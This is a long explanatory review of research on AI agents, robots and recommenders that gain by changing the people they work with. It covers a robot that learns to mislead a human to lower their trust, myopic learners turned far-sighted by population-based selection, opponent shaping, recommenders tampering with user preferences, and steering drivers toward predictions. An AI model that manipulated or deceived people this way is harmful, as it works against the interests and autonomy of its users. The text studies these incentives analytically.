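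Bad advice moves trust away from 0.5 faster than good advice does. If α and β are both 50, one correct recommendation raises trust from 0.5 to about 0.55, while one wrong recommendation lowers it to about 0.42. Bad advice also has no immediate downside, because a person with a trust level of 0.5 is equally likely to wear the gear whatever the robot recommends. The robot's best policy near this point is therefore to mislead the person in order to lower their trust.

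The disuse model doesn't produce this behavior. In that model, a person who ignores the robot relies on less accurate information about the threat, so distrust makes the mission go worse. When Guo and colleagues instead assumed that the person's information was more accurate, the robot did best when trust was low and the person was left to decide.

#### The trust-seeking reward

To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues add a bonus whenever the robot's advice turns out to be right. At site k the bonus is

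λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)),

which is about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the last. They didn't simply reward the highest possible trust, because an earlier experiment had found that this may not help the team. That experiment, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), used a table-clearing robot, and people's trust in it rose with its successes and fell with its failures.

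With the bonus, the robot gives sincere advice even when trust is slightly below 0.5, as long as many sites remain. At the last site, it still gives the opposite advice to a distrustful person. The table shows averages over 10,000 runs per condition for an accurate robot that expected reverse psychology from a person whose trust started at 0.33.

| When not following advice, the person | Robot's reward | Mission score | Final trust |
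|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Task only | −768 | 0.22 |
| Does the opposite | Task plus trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
| Uses their own judgment | Task only | −809 | 0.22 |
| Uses their own judgment | Task plus trust bonus | −763 | 0.35 |

The bonus lowered the mission score by 65 points when the robot was right about the person and raised it by 46 when the robot was wrong, because manipulating the person then hurt the mission too. A robot that correctly expected the person to use their own judgment did better still without the bonus, with a score of −711 and a final trust of 0.48. When trust started at 0.67 and the person did use reverse psychology, the bonus lowered the score only from −798 to −801 and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

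A robot can also learn the same strategy from reward. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game in which a robot advises its teammate on whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. They trained the robot with conservative Q-learning, the method Hong and colleagues used, on data from a robot that gave random advice. When rewarded only for the team's results, the trained robot tried to steer a distrustful teammate towards one choice by advising the other. Yu and colleagues also responded by adding trust to the reward.

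These teammates were all simulated. Guo and colleagues took the idea of reverse psychology from research on how people deal with each other, and real people's trust doesn't always follow their formula. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), the formula predicted most participants' trust well, but some people's trust swung widely and others' stayed near zero. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found the same three types in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022). A robot would gain little by trying to lower the trust of someone who never trusted it, and it couldn't reliably predict the result with someone whose trust keeps swinging.

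### Recent studies with people

More recent agents have learned to take the lead. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version of Overcooked in which two players must settle on one of three salads without communicating. They first trained artificial partners alongside cooks with fixed habits, and these partners learned to wait for the other player to choose a salad. They then trained an agent with these partners, and it learned to commit to a salad first. It did so in about 80 percent of games, and its partner adopted its choice in 84 percent of those.

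The agent simply led when any partner could make any salad. When each partner could make only some of the salads, and the agent didn't know which, it first picked up one ingredient and held it to see how the partner reacted. In 61 percent of the games where the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched to one they could use. The robot in the soup example gains in a similar way by leaving an informed cook free.

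In a test with 25 people, the person and the agent delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of games, compared with 52.0 percent when people played with the strongest rival agent. Their success rate also rose over the five games of a round. Biswas and colleagues measured deliveries, workload and people's ratings of the agent, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from people following the agent and how much from the agent following them.

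Other robots influence people with milder prompts. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a robot handing over objects used visual cues to guide people, without speaking, toward the action it had planned for them to take. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) steers a person toward points where their next choice will reveal their goal, such as a junction where the routes to different destinations split. The person becomes easier to predict because they choose sooner, but the choice is still theirs. An agent can also do all the adjusting itself. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent that inferred its partner's strategy and adapted to it achieved higher team scores than two alternatives in an Overcooked study with 119 participants.

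Sagheb and colleagues found that an agent may have to become less predictable to keep its influence over people. Eleven people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone whose reward included a bonus for keeping them uncertain about its goals. The drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late, and it spent less time backing away from people than a drone that used the standard leader-follower method. In their driving study, 20 people rated the car that kept its influence as the hardest to predict and reported changing their own driving more. The robots and people in these experiments had competing goals, so the results may not apply to partners who share a score.

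None of these studies measured how varied people's behavior was before and after an agent influenced it. The score is a poor substitute, since the total number of deliveries in Overcooked games reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) stayed steady while the shares delivered by the person and the agent varied. Suitable measures exist, such as the entropy of players' actions, which *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) calculated for the cooperative card game Hanabi. But it did so only for artificial agents playing with each other, not for the 241 people who rated the agents.

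The closest evidence on how varied people's behavior is comes from comparisons between groups. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI. With a person, about 40 percent used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With an AI, nobody used tit-for-tat, and 40 percent cooperated unconditionally. The top strategy was therefore no more common with an AI than with a person, although cooperation was so frequent that the two strategies were often hard to tell apart. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared the diversity of ideas in groups that mixed people and AI agents with that in groups of only one kind. The AI agents used a wider range of words when they worked with people, while people's diversity hardly changed.

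A before-and-after study would also need a comparison group, because people can become more alike just by practicing a task. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), participants searched a map with an artificial teammate they could command. Groups that had prepared in different ways used different strategies in the first two rounds but converged on similar ones in the last two. Most people came to prefer splitting the map in half and sending the agent to search the other side.

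## Incentives to change the people a system learns from

Most of the learning agents described so far learned from later rewards as well as immediate ones, so an action that changed a partner could increase their reward during training. To prevent this, a designer might make the agent myopic, so that it learns only from immediate reward, or train it only to predict what people do. Krueger and colleagues found that such a system can still come to act as though it were planning ahead if a second process chooses among versions of it.

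### Changing who is there and changing how they behave

*Auto-induced distribution shift* is a change that a system's behavior causes in its own input data. Suppose engineers train a crash predictor on summer driving. When winter brings snow, the data shift, but the predictor didn't cause the change. If the predictor warns drivers and they brake, the crashes it predicted don't happen. Krueger and colleagues count this as auto-induced shift, and as desirable, because the predictor was meant to reduce crashes.

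The shift can take two forms. Suppose a news site's recommender correctly predicts the clicks of half the readers 90 percent of the time and those of the other half 50 percent of the time, for an overall accuracy of 70 percent. If the less predictable half stop visiting, accuracy rises to 90 percent, although the recommender has become no better at predicting anyone. This is *covariate shift*, a change in who uses the site. If they stay but start clicking as predicted 80 percent of the time, accuracy rises to 85 percent. This is *concept shift*, a change in how the same people behave.

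Krueger and colleagues illustrate the first form with a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. They illustrate the second with a false news story that people find more believable after seeing it once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar pair of feedback loops. In one, a system's decisions shrink some groups, which may eventually vanish from its training data. In the other, the decisions change individual people's characteristics.

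A kitchen robot could raise its score by causing either covariate shift or concept shift. It would cause covariate shift by being so unpleasant to erratic cooks that only predictable ones keep working with it, which wouldn't change how anyone cooks. It would cause concept shift by getting an erratic cook to settle into a routine.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate three questions about an incentive. The first is whether it is *present*, meaning that the behavior would improve performance. Losing hard-to-predict readers would improve the news site's recommender's performance, so it has an incentive to drive them away, whether or not its training could ever lead it to do so.

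An incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behavior it rewards more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*. If training scores each recommendation only by the next click, it doesn't connect today's article with who visits tomorrow, so the incentive to drive readers away should stay hidden. A model could also score higher on a test by memorizing the answers, and researchers routinely hide that incentive by keeping test questions out of the training data.

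A learner *pursues* an incentive if it does what the incentive rewards. A recommender might fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away, or because keeping everyone and changing their interests earns more reward.

Watching what a system does therefore can't settle whether an incentive is hidden from it, so Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it. A learner that pursues the incentive fails the test.

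### Paying now to make something predictable later

The first test uses *supervised learning*, in which a model learns to predict answers instead of choosing actions. At each step the model predicts two numbers. The first has mean 0 and a variance of either σ² or zero, depending on a hidden state. The second always comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 at the next step; otherwise it will vary.

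The loss is the squared error, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. Predicting c for the second number instead adds c² to the expected error, and c² is about 0.25 when c is just above 0.5. But this prediction also reduces the expected error on the first number by σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, a model that always predicts 0 and 0 has an expected total error of 2 per step, while a model that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25. The incentive is present whenever σ² is more than 0.25.

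The first number's average never changes, so the whole gain comes from the number becoming predictable. The test therefore isolates the effect of predictability better than the kitchen, where forcing a dish also changes how many points a match is worth.

Ordinary training should not find this strategy, because *gradient descent* nudges each prediction in the direction that reduces the current error. For the second number, the expected slope is 2c, which always pushes the prediction back toward 0. That slope doesn't include the prediction's effect on the next step's error.

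### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test is for a reinforcement learner. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent's move is whatever the agent itself did in the previous round, which it can't see. Its rewards are:

| Agent's previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more in the current round than cooperating, whatever it did last time, but cooperating raises its next reward by 1. An agent with discount factor γ therefore gains from cooperating only if γ is more than 0.5. A myopic agent has a γ of 0, so it should defect every time, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0.

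"Cooperating" is the failure here because, like SILI's detour past the speaker, it gives up reward now for an easier situation later, and a learner meant to ignore the future should not do that. In Krueger and colleagues' setup, one adjustable number sets the agent's probability of defecting. A standard method called REINFORCE tunes that number using only the immediate reward.

### What selection among learners does

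Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, weak learners copy the network weights and training settings of stronger ones, and the method then randomly varies the settings. In the unit tests, the method ranked learners only by their score on the last step of the interval, then replaced the bottom 20 percent with copies of the top 20 percent.

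The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the learners now often failed. They failed more when the population was larger and selection was more frequent. A larger population is more likely to contain a few learners that happen to behave far-sightedly, and frequent selection gives them more chances to spread.

Some arithmetic shows how one reward can push in opposite directions. Suppose a learner cooperates with a steady probability q. Its average reward is

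q − 0.5q − 0.5 = 0.5q − 0.5.

A learner's reward is higher if it cooperated in the previous round and lower if it cooperates now. A learner that cooperates with probability q = 0.9 averages a reward of −0.05, while one with q = 0.1 averages −0.45, so selection favors the learner that cooperates more. REINFORCE, however, treats the previous move as fixed and counts only the loss from cooperating now. Each learner's own training therefore lowers q, while the selection step keeps copying learners with high q.

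Krueger and colleagues also describe a case in which five learners undergo selection after every round. All five cooperate and earn 0. One then switches to defecting and earns 0.5 because its own past move was to cooperate. A second learner therefore copies it. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 and the original earns −0.5. If we carry the payoffs forward, both defectors then earn −0.5 while the other three still earn 0, and copies of the cooperators replace both defectors within a few more rounds.

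It is harder for cooperators to invade a population of defectors. A lone cooperator gets −1 in its first round, so if selection follows immediately, population based training discards it before it benefits from cooperating. Selection can favor agents that accept an early loss only if the benefit arrives before the next ranking. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the method as greedy and finds that this can hurt performance later in training.

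### A longer horizon and a telling correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the failures and ran a control experiment for each. One is that selection works over a longer horizon than the learners do. To test this, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process, which adjusted the learners to maximize the sum of their rewards over the last T steps. The learners cooperated when T was more than 1 but not when T was 1, as this explanation predicts.

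However, population-based training produced failures even with an interval of one step, when it used only a single reward. The other explanation is that a learner's present policy is correlated with its past action. A learner that is likely to cooperate now was probably also likely to cooperate just before, so even a single reward tends to include the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

The control for this explanation used Q-learning that gave no weight to future rewards, with no selection among learners. The agent keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average, but it chooses at random 10 percent of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect.

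But the previous move is usually the same as the current one. An agent that has settled on cooperating gets about −0.05 for cooperating. Its occasional random defections earn 0.5, which makes defecting look better, so it switches. It then earns −0.5 each round until the average for defecting drops below the average for cooperating, and it switches back. In the failed runs, both averages stayed around −0.07, and the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

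This happened in 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues first show, and in 10 of 30 once they had run more. It also needed a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its initial past move to "cooperate". Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. The behavior persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they have no proof that it lasts forever. The result is good evidence that a myopic learner can fail this way, but it doesn't reliably show how often one would.

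Later theory helps explain why the averages never settled. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes work by Bell and colleagues on environments whose rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. In these environments, agents that learn a value for each action can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one whose actions still look best once the agent is following it. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable, because defecting looks better to an agent that always cooperates.

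Myopia is therefore less of a guarantee than it appears. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) supports a similar conclusion with different arguments. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence and makes others not worth pursuing, as when γ is below 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. But the paper also cites examples in which a one-step horizon creates an incentive to influence people, and an argument that a longer horizon can remove some incentives.

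### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next looked for the same effect in a toy news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict which article each type will click and puts one article at the top. The reader's type then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes the top article, which produces covariate shift. The type's interest in that kind of article also always grows, which produces concept shift.

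The researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the readership. In one condition, the less accurate recommenders copied the more accurate ones every 10 steps. In the other, each recommender learned alone. Each condition had 20 trials, with the same random seeds used in both.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the readership and its interests change faster, and those interests ended up further from where they began. Within a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of a single type of reader.

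Since accurate recommenders might cause more drift in any case, Krueger and colleagues also compared the two conditions at equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused less drift than those that learned alone when accuracy was below about 60 percent, and more when it was above. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. The comparison can't fully establish this, because drift also raises accuracy. A recommender may be in the high-accuracy group partly because its readers have already become easier to predict.

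The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so recommendations always change people there, with or without selection. The experiment tests only whether a change in training leads the system to exploit the drift, not whether recommendations change people. The system did exploit it, as long as the types of reader started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

In another simulation, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found that a standard Q-learning recommender could learn, without selection, to make recommendations that shifted its simulated users' preferences.

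### Choosing the robot with the simplest cook

The same reasoning can apply to a collaborative agent, though Krueger and colleagues did not test this inference from the unit tests. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of the kitchen robot for a month, each with its own cook. Every robot is myopic, learning only from the points for the current dish. The cooks make dish B with probability 0.6, so a robot that starts on B averages 6 points.

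One version happens to lay out the ingredients for B every morning, which lowers its score by 0.5 points per dish. Its cook gradually gets used to making B and by the end of the month makes it 95 percent of the time. The robot now averages 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 points, and the company installs copies of it everywhere. Before the 0.5-point deduction, the robot gained 3.5 points, of which 0.7 come from the cook making the better dish more often and 2.8 from the cook being easier to predict. The company has therefore selected the robot mainly for making its cook more predictable, although it never rewarded any robot for doing so.

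This can happen only if each version of the robot stays with the same person long enough to change them and the company compares scores after the change. The habit also has to survive the robot's own training, which would tend to remove any behavior that lowers its immediate score. Krueger and colleagues largely prevented failures in the unit tests by rotating learners between environments, so that when one learner gave up immediate reward, the next learner got the benefit.

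Luck also weakens the selection. A robot whose cook was regular from the start will score 9 or more too, but a copy of that robot in another kitchen will have a different cook. If the company compared only a few robots once, it would often copy the lucky ones. Over many rounds, a habit that reliably makes cooks regular should prevail, because it works in every kitchen that gets a copy.

People can carry out the selection step themselves by deploying two versions and keeping the one that does better. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes an old and a new language model that help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something difficult next.

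After one routine request each, 80 of the 90 users who continue with the new model make a difficult request, compared with 10 of 90 with the old model. The success rate on this second request is 72.2 percent for the new model and 83.3 percent for the old one. Li splits such a gap into two parts. On the old model's mix of requests, the new model would have scored 4.4 points higher than the old one. The harder mix of requests it led to lowers its score by 15.6 points. A company that compared only success rates would keep the old model, despite it being worse, because its users make easier requests.

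Li's analysis is theoretical and uses invented numbers, but its selection step is an ordinary live experiment. A model could also gain an advantage by suggesting easy follow-up tasks, without getting better at any of them.

### Selection with partners who learn

The closest experimental tests come from research on *opponent shaping*, in which an agent learns to steer how another player learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats each whole game as a single step in a larger game. As *Leading the Pack* (2023) explains, the other player learns after every game, while the agent is trained on its total score across the series. That total includes games played after the agent has had time to change how the other player behaves.

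Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained such agents with evolution strategies, which try random variations of an agent and move it toward those that score best. In one game, players collect "Cooperate" and "Defect" coins, and the mix they hold sets how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. The trained agent began each series by taking almost all the coins, especially the Defect ones. Its partner could find only Cooperate coins and learned to keep collecting them because they earned it some points. The agent eventually earned about 22.4 points per episode and its partner 21.5, while two players learning independently earned 5.6 each.

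The agent influenced its partner by removing options, much like hiding the crate of ingredients, and selection on the total score was enough to produce this strategy. But the strategy did not clearly make the partner more predictable. About 60 percent of the coins the partner collected were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10 percent for independent learners. If those averages applied in every game, the uncertainty about whether the partner would cooperate would have risen from 0.47 bits to 0.97. The agent benefited because its partner's new behavior was better for both of them.

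In another game with colored coins, agents used a cruder method of reaching every coin before their inexperienced partners could, and the partners hardly learned at all. Khan and colleagues treated this as a flaw in the test and recommended checking that a partner can still learn against a skilled opponent.

Stronger evidence of simplification comes from language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small model play Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. When both copies learned in the ordinary way, they stayed close to random play and earned about 0 on average. The researchers then trained one copy on its total reward across five episodes, while its opponent learned after each episode. The trained copy earned 0.99 per round out of a possible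 1, so it matched its opponent about 99.5 percent of the time.

The two players still chose heads and tails about equally often, but the trained agent could anticipate almost every move its opponent made. Extra information alone did not explain this. An agent that saw a summary of the episode so far, but did not train across its opponent's updates, could not steer its opponent effectively.

In a game where both players gain by coordinating on the riskier of two choices, the same method raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. The partner gained as much as the agent in this game but lost heavily in Matching Pennies, so the effect of the agent's influence on the partner depended on the payoffs rather than the training method.

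A partner can be steered this way even if its weights never change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to adapt to each co-player within a single episode. A new agent trained against them used that adaptability to force them to cooperate on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained against each other, they pushed each other toward cooperation instead.

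These partners were all algorithms, and the researchers set out to produce influence. They trained the agents on scores from a whole series of games, so the incentive was not hidden. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests do use myopic learners and a hidden incentive, but they include no partner. A direct test of the kitchen inference would select among myopic agents based on their scores with the same people over many sessions. It would then measure whether those people became more predictable than people whose agents had not gone through selection.

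## Recommenders, chat assistants and the predictability of their users

Social media feeds come close to the conditions for such a test. They serve the same people for years, and platforms keep comparing versions to see which scores better. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that algorithms that select content to maximize clicks "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour", and that this may be adding to political polarization. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, quote Russell's explanation from the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a feed can offer predictable users items they are likely to click, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

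The argument holds only if the system optimizes over a long enough period for a change in the user to increase its reward, predictable users click more, and content can make users more predictable.

### Optimizing past the next click

Shmueli and Tafti list platforms that have used reinforcement learning, citing work from about 2010 to 2020. TikTok, Pandora, Instagram and YouTube used it to choose recommendations, and Facebook used it to make people more or less likely to click a notification. LinkedIn and Yahoo used *bandits*, a simpler method that usually treats each recommendation as a separate choice with its own reward.

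The use of reinforcement learning doesn't establish that a system plans far enough ahead to benefit from changing users' tastes. If that change takes 50 visits, a click after it counts for about half a percent of a click now with a discount factor of 0.9 per visit, and about 60 percent with a factor of 0.99. Shmueli and Tafti's list doesn't include discount factors, so it only partly supports the first premise. A myopic recommender could also come to act far-sightedly if the platform keeps whichever version scores best, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service.

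A feed can also change its users when the change does not increase its reward. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyzes a bandit that treats people's preferences as fixed, while the preferences of its modeled users respond to what it recommends, so any shift is a side effect. A change in the users of a real feed therefore does not by itself show that the feed was optimizing for it.

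### Whether predictable users click more

Suppose a feed shows one item per visit, and a user clicks if it covers the topic they want that day. One user wants football on 90 percent of days and cooking on the rest. The feed gets 0.9 clicks per visit from this user by always showing football. Another user wants each topic half the time, so the feed gets only 0.5. The difference comes entirely from predictability, because both users would click every time if the feed always showed the topic they wanted.

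If the feed shows two items, it can offer one of each, and both users click on every visit. Real feeds show many items at once, so knowing exactly what a user wants matters less. As with the cooks, predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who never clicks is predictable but gives the feed no reward.

A study of Spotify listeners (abstract on Paper Digest) gives some support to each side. In a randomized experiment, recommendations worked better for people who listened to a narrower range of music, as Russell's argument would suggest. But people with a broader range were more likely to become paying subscribers and to stay. If the broader range is part of the reason they stay, a system rewarded for subscriptions would have an incentive to widen people's listening, while one rewarded for responses to its recommendations would have an incentive to narrow it. Listeners who broadened their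 range over time did so by relying less on recommendations.

The study is only an indirect test of whether people with extreme political views click more predictably, and it can't confirm that they do, because it concerns music and a broad range of choices can still be predictable. The premise is plausible for a feed with few slots and a reward based on clicks.

### Whether content can change people

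The best evidence that a feed can have lasting effects comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one used X more than those who stayed. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Among participants whose accounts the researchers could examine, 11.7 percent of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed.

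Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, though people who initially chose different feeds may also differ in other ways. A lasting change would be worth more to a system that plans ahead, because it would keep affecting clicks long after the system caused it.

However, Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions and behavior, not predictability. If a feed moves someone from reliably liberal posts to reliably conservative ones, their clicks are no easier to predict. The experiment also found no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties, in either direction.

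Shorter exposure seems to affect users much less. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a copy of YouTube and had 7,851 people choose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some saw recommendations that mostly agreed with the last video, and others saw an even mix. The difference in recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but it hardly changed their opinions. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes the final version of the study, which had four experiments and about 9,000 people. It reports that the effects on viewing were also limited, and that the only notable shift in opinion was a slight move to the right among conservatives.

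Participants in those experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the results don't rule out slow change. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* proposes a three-month test with 500 people, in which a browser extension replaces some of YouTube's personalized recommendations with generic ones. Researchers could adapt this design to test Russell's claim by showing everyone the same menu of videos at the end and comparing how well one model predicts each group's choices.

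#### Learning about content or acquiring a taste for it

Even a lasting change in what someone clicks on doesn't necessarily mean that what they want has changed. Suppose a feed introduces a viewer to a woodworking channel, and the viewer then watches every new video on it. The viewer's clicks are now easier to predict, but the viewer may always have liked woodworking and not known about the channel.

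Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, examined this with more than 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens over six months. For each user, they randomly divided the site's 750 highest-ranked films into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group. It never recommended films from the second, but the researchers asked users how good they expected some of them to be, which at least drew attention to them. The third group was a control. Users watched about 1.2 percent of the control films, 1.4 percent of the films in the attention-only group and 3.0 percent of the films in the recommended group.

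Recommendations also changed what people believed. If a user had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. In a later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2024) concluded that recommendations influenced users more by giving them information than by drawing their attention to a film, especially when the users were less experienced.

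People can therefore move toward a system's predictions because they have learned something, which supports the objection. The experiment doesn't rule out a change in taste as well, since it measured beliefs about films that people hadn't yet seen. Whether users learned something or changed their tastes matters more for judging whether they were harmed than for understanding the system's incentive. A system rewarded for clicks gains just as much from a viewer who discovers a channel as from one who develops a new taste.

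A system that can match people's existing tastes may have less reason to change them, but it still has an incentive to because it can do both. Good matching has a large, immediate benefit. Using a model of viewers' choices on Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent. A learning system would probably find this benefit long before it detected a small, delayed benefit from changing someone.

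Russell's mechanism is possible, and simulated recommenders have exploited changes in their users, including in a 2022 study led by Micah Carroll. But none of these experiments with real users measured whether people became easier to predict, or compared a feed that would benefit from more predictable users with one that would not. The claim that feeds already make people more predictable therefore goes beyond the evidence.

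### Moving behavior toward a prediction

A feed that maximizes clicks gains only indirectly from having predictable users. Shmueli and Tafti consider a platform that gains directly, because it sells predictions and wants them to look accurate. Their scenario is fictitious, and they offer no evidence that any company has made its users more predictable for this reason.

In the scenario, a ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers will use its app while driving. The company makes predictions for a sample of drivers, and over the next week it varies the notifications it sends each driver to bring their behavior closer to its prediction. It then shows the insurer how accurate the predictions were. If the company predicted that someone would drive dangerously, it would push them to do so.

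To see how steering changes the error, let x be what the company knows about a driver. Without steering, drivers with profile x behave as

y = f(x) + ε,

where f(x) is their true average and ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The company's prediction, f̂(x), depends on which data it happened to train on. Over many possible training samples, the prediction has mean m and variance V. The bias b is the true mean minus the mean prediction, f(x) − m. The expected squared error is then

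σ² + b² + V.

Now suppose steering changes the drivers' average behavior by Δ and the variance of the noise to σ̃². The prediction error becomes

noise + (Δ + b) − (f̂(x) − m).

The noise and the last term both average zero and are independent of each other, so when we square this and take the average, the cross terms vanish. The expected error under steering is

σ̃² + (Δ + b)² + V.

Suppose drivers with a certain profile use the app 12 times a week on average, while the mean prediction is 10, so the bias is 2. If the noise variance is 4 and the model variance is 1, the expected squared error is 2² + 4 + 1 = 9. If steering lowers average use by 2 and reduces the noise variance to 1, the error falls to 0² + 1 + 1 = 2.

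Removing the bias accounts for 4 of this reduction of 7, and reducing the noise accounts for 3. Only the lower noise means that the drivers vary less. The rest comes from shifting their average use to what the model already predicted, which would work even if they were as erratic as before. Too much steering would bring the bias back. If average use fell by 4, the squared term would be 4 again, the same as without steering.

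In this example, the drivers end up safer because they use the app less. If the mean prediction had been 14, the bias would have been −2, and the company could have reduced the error just as much by making them use the app two more times a week. The formula does not account for whether the change is good for the driver or the insurer.

The noise term also combines differences between drivers with the same profile and each driver's variation from week to week. A lower σ̃² could mean that the drivers have become more alike, that each has become more regular, or both.

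The model variance stays at 1 because Δ in the formula does not depend on which training sample the company used. If the company instead steered each driver toward the exact number it had predicted, the driver's behavior would vary with the prediction, and the model variance could shrink too.

The insurer would have trouble noticing any of this. Shmueli and Tafti point out that an ordinary A/B test would spread the steered drivers evenly over both groups, so the effect would cancel out. The accuracy would disappear once the company stopped steering, or when the insurer bought predictions for other drivers. To judge the model, the insurer would need to know the model's error on drivers the company had not steered.

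### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

People may also change their behavior just because they think an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports four experiments with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's problem. One box always contained $1. The other contained $3 if the AI had predicted the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more. But some people treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted, and give up the guaranteed dollar in the hope of finding $3.

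In the first two experiments, a random device filled the second box for the comparison group. The third experiment used everyday decisions with the same structure, such as a decision about a job interview.

| Experiment | Participants | Gave up the sure reward after an AI prediction | Gave it up in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 200 | 41% | 26% |
| Single choice, no contact with the AI or device | 601 in total | 45.0% | 15.3% |
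| Single choice after contact with the AI or device | (same 601) | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Everyday scenarios | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% |

In the first two experiments combined, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The effect also appeared when the prediction came from a human expert, with 36.6 percent of participants giving up the sure reward in the everyday scenarios.

People became harder to predict as a group when they thought an AI had predicted them, because some changed how they reasoned and others did not. In the second experiment, guessing that everyone would take both boxes would have been right about 85 percent of the time when a random device filled the box. When participants had no contact with the AI but thought it had predicted them, the same guess would have been right only 55 percent of the time.

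In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds with fixed predictions. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 percent to 59.2 percent as participants adapted. Participants who were always predicted to take two boxes kept finding the second box empty, which probably taught many of them to take the dollar as well. Even so, 30.6 percent still left the dollar behind in the last round.

By the last round, always predicting two boxes was right about 69 percent of the time, while always predicting one box was right only about half the time. A company that compared the two systems and kept the more accurate one would be selecting for its effect on participants, since the two don't differ in forecasting skill.

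People can also react to a recommender in ways that make their preferences harder to infer. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that users adapt their behavior to shape what an algorithm will show them later. For example, someone might skip a video they like to avoid a feed full of similar ones, which gives the system misleading evidence about their tastes.

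### Chat assistants trained on approval

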